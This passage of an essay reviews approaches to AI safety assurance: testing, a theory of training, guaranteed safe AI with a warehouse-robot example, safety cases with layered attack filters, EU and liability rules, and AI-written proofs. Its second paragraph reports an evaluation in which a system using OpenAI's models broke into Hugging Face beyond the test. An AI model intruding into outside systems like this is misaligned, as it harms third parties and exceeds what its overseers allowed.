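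Safeguards can introduce faults of their own. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, one as a backup for the other. Every software problem in flight testing came from the system that managed the backup, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

Even testing can do harm. Taylor describes a summer 2026 evaluation in which a system using OpenAI's models was supposed to demonstrate its hacking ability. It found a security loophole and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

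These objections limit what a test record can support, but testing is still useful. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for a tool that suggests film titles but would be far too high for one that sets drug doses without a pharmacist's check.

### A predictive science of training

Simon and colleagues hope to replace some of this trial and error with theory. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory would identify what to measure. Like LeCun, they cite the steam engine and the aeroplane, but they stress the theory that came afterwards. Aerodynamics, for example, led to better aircraft and explained how birds fly.

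Sceptics object that theorists have been trying for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that most of the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Sceptics also object that current theory covers only very simple models. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts are already useful, for example in choosing the settings of large models.

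Others say that a model's high-level behaviour, such as its goals and personality, is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare the study of behaviour to psychology, the study of internal mechanisms to biology and their own work to physics, and they expect all three to be necessary. They also accept that a theory of training needs a theory of data to go with it.

These are good reasons to fund the research but weaker reasons to expect help with guardrails soon, because the useful partial theories predict average loss and good settings. An engineer who wants to know how often a chatbot will invent a court case still has to test the chatbot.

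### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while people walk at up to 1.5 metres a second. The robot needs half a second and 0.5 metres to stop, and in that time a person can cover 0.75 metres. If simple software makes the robot brake whenever anyone comes within 1.25 metres, the robot cannot hit anyone while it is moving, whatever route a neural network has chosen, so nobody has to verify the network. But the proof assumes a perfect sensor that reacts instantly, and it fails if someone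 runs, because a person moving at 5 metres a second covers 2.5 metres before the robot stops.

The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model pessimistic, for example by assuming that everyone runs. They accept that words such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. To justify the effort, they report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

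Critics doubt that formal verification can be applied to the systems people worry about. Nguyen observes that it is difficult to scale to modern networks, or else works only where someone can state precisely what counts as correct. Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning, Yao argues, because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but teaching a network to be safe would require such a list.

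That conclusion does not follow. Networks routinely learn to label new photographs correctly without a complete list of rules, and an engineer can put a simple, provable limit around a network, as with the robot. Yao is right on the narrower point that a verifier needs a written specification, and that people often give neural networks tasks for which nobody can write one.

### Safety cases

A less demanding proposal is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, which may come from proofs, tests or both. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to be required to make such a case, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already are. Society would set the acceptable frequency of accidents of each size.

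Suppose a developer claims that no more than one attack in a million gets past two filters. Testing this directly would take about 3 million failure-free trials. The developer could instead run 3,000 trials on each filter, show that each misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, and argue that their misses are independent. Multiplying the two rates then gives one in a million from 6,000 trials in total.

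The benefit of combining filters disappears if they miss the same failures. A safety case puts the assumption that the filters fail independently in writing, so a regulator can challenge it, but it does not remove the problem. The safety case also needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it, because the developer has a strong incentive to present the evidence favourably.

### Rules on use, liability and European law

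Dhar and Sedoc think the technology can't provide hard guarantees, so lawmakers should regulate its uses. For each use, the operator would state how much the system's answers vary and what the system must not do. An AI companion might need age checks and a way to detect users at risk, while a financial tool might have to disclose its expected variation. They expect AI companies to set up compliance departments, as banks did after regulators fined many of them in the 1990s.

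Regulating systems by their use fits the evidence on testing, because an error rate means little unless we know what the system is for. Users also need to know more than how much a model's answers vary, since a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai every time is consistent but wrong.

Liability is another option, and the steamboat law of 1838 is a discouraging precedent. It treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. The large AI companies could pay more easily, but a victim would still have to trace the harm to a particular answer. The 1852 law dropped the presumption of negligence and relied on inspection, with much better results.

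Who pays the testers also matters. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI testing programme and now runs an AI company, criticises a proposal for a standards body funded by the leading AI laboratories. Taylor would have the government publish tests and require its agencies to buy systems that come with results stating what the testers checked, how they checked it and how uncertain the findings are. The US government has bought cryptographic equipment in a similar way since 1995.

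Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it doesn't require proof. The systems' instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, the systems must also include measures against adversarial examples, which the Act mentions by name. The Act sets no minimum accuracy or perturbation budget.

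These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most ordinary chatbots are outside the high-risk category. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

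### AI systems as theorists

AI systems now prove major theorems, so they might supply the missing theory. Taylor describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone can download the proofs and have a computer check them in minutes, without trusting the model that wrote them.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect breakthroughs to come from human experts working with AI. That forecast looks less secure now. Their stronger reply is that anyone who wants people to oversee AI systems needs a theory people can follow, which a correct proof may not provide.

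A theorem prover also needs an exact statement to prove. Mathematicians had refined the statements of the famous open problems over decades, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "this chatbot rarely makes things up". That would require a definition of truth for ordinary language and a description of what users will ask. AI could help find these definitions, but no proof checker can confirm that a definition captures what people mean. AI could help much sooner by finding tighter proofs where an exact statement already exists, as it does for the robustness of an image classifier to small changes in its input.

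Ordinary software is easier to verify than a trained network. The specification can be short: a sorting program's output must contain the same items as its input, in order. A programmer also wrote each part for a purpose, and a proof can follow that design. A trained network has no such design. With 1,000 ReLU units, each on or off, it has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of activity, and training leaves no record of what each pattern is for.

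The specification is usually the harder part. Simon and colleagues invite readers to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is difficult. Robustness certificates don't require such a function, because a verifier can check that a label stays the same under small changes to the input without a definition of a cat.

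One way round this is to have AI write ordinary programs and prove them correct, so that the finished product doesn't contain the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among several routes to guaranteed safety, but illustrates its limits with a physicist who can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not how they recognise their own mother. Judging whether a summary is faithful to a court's opinion seems closer to the second task.
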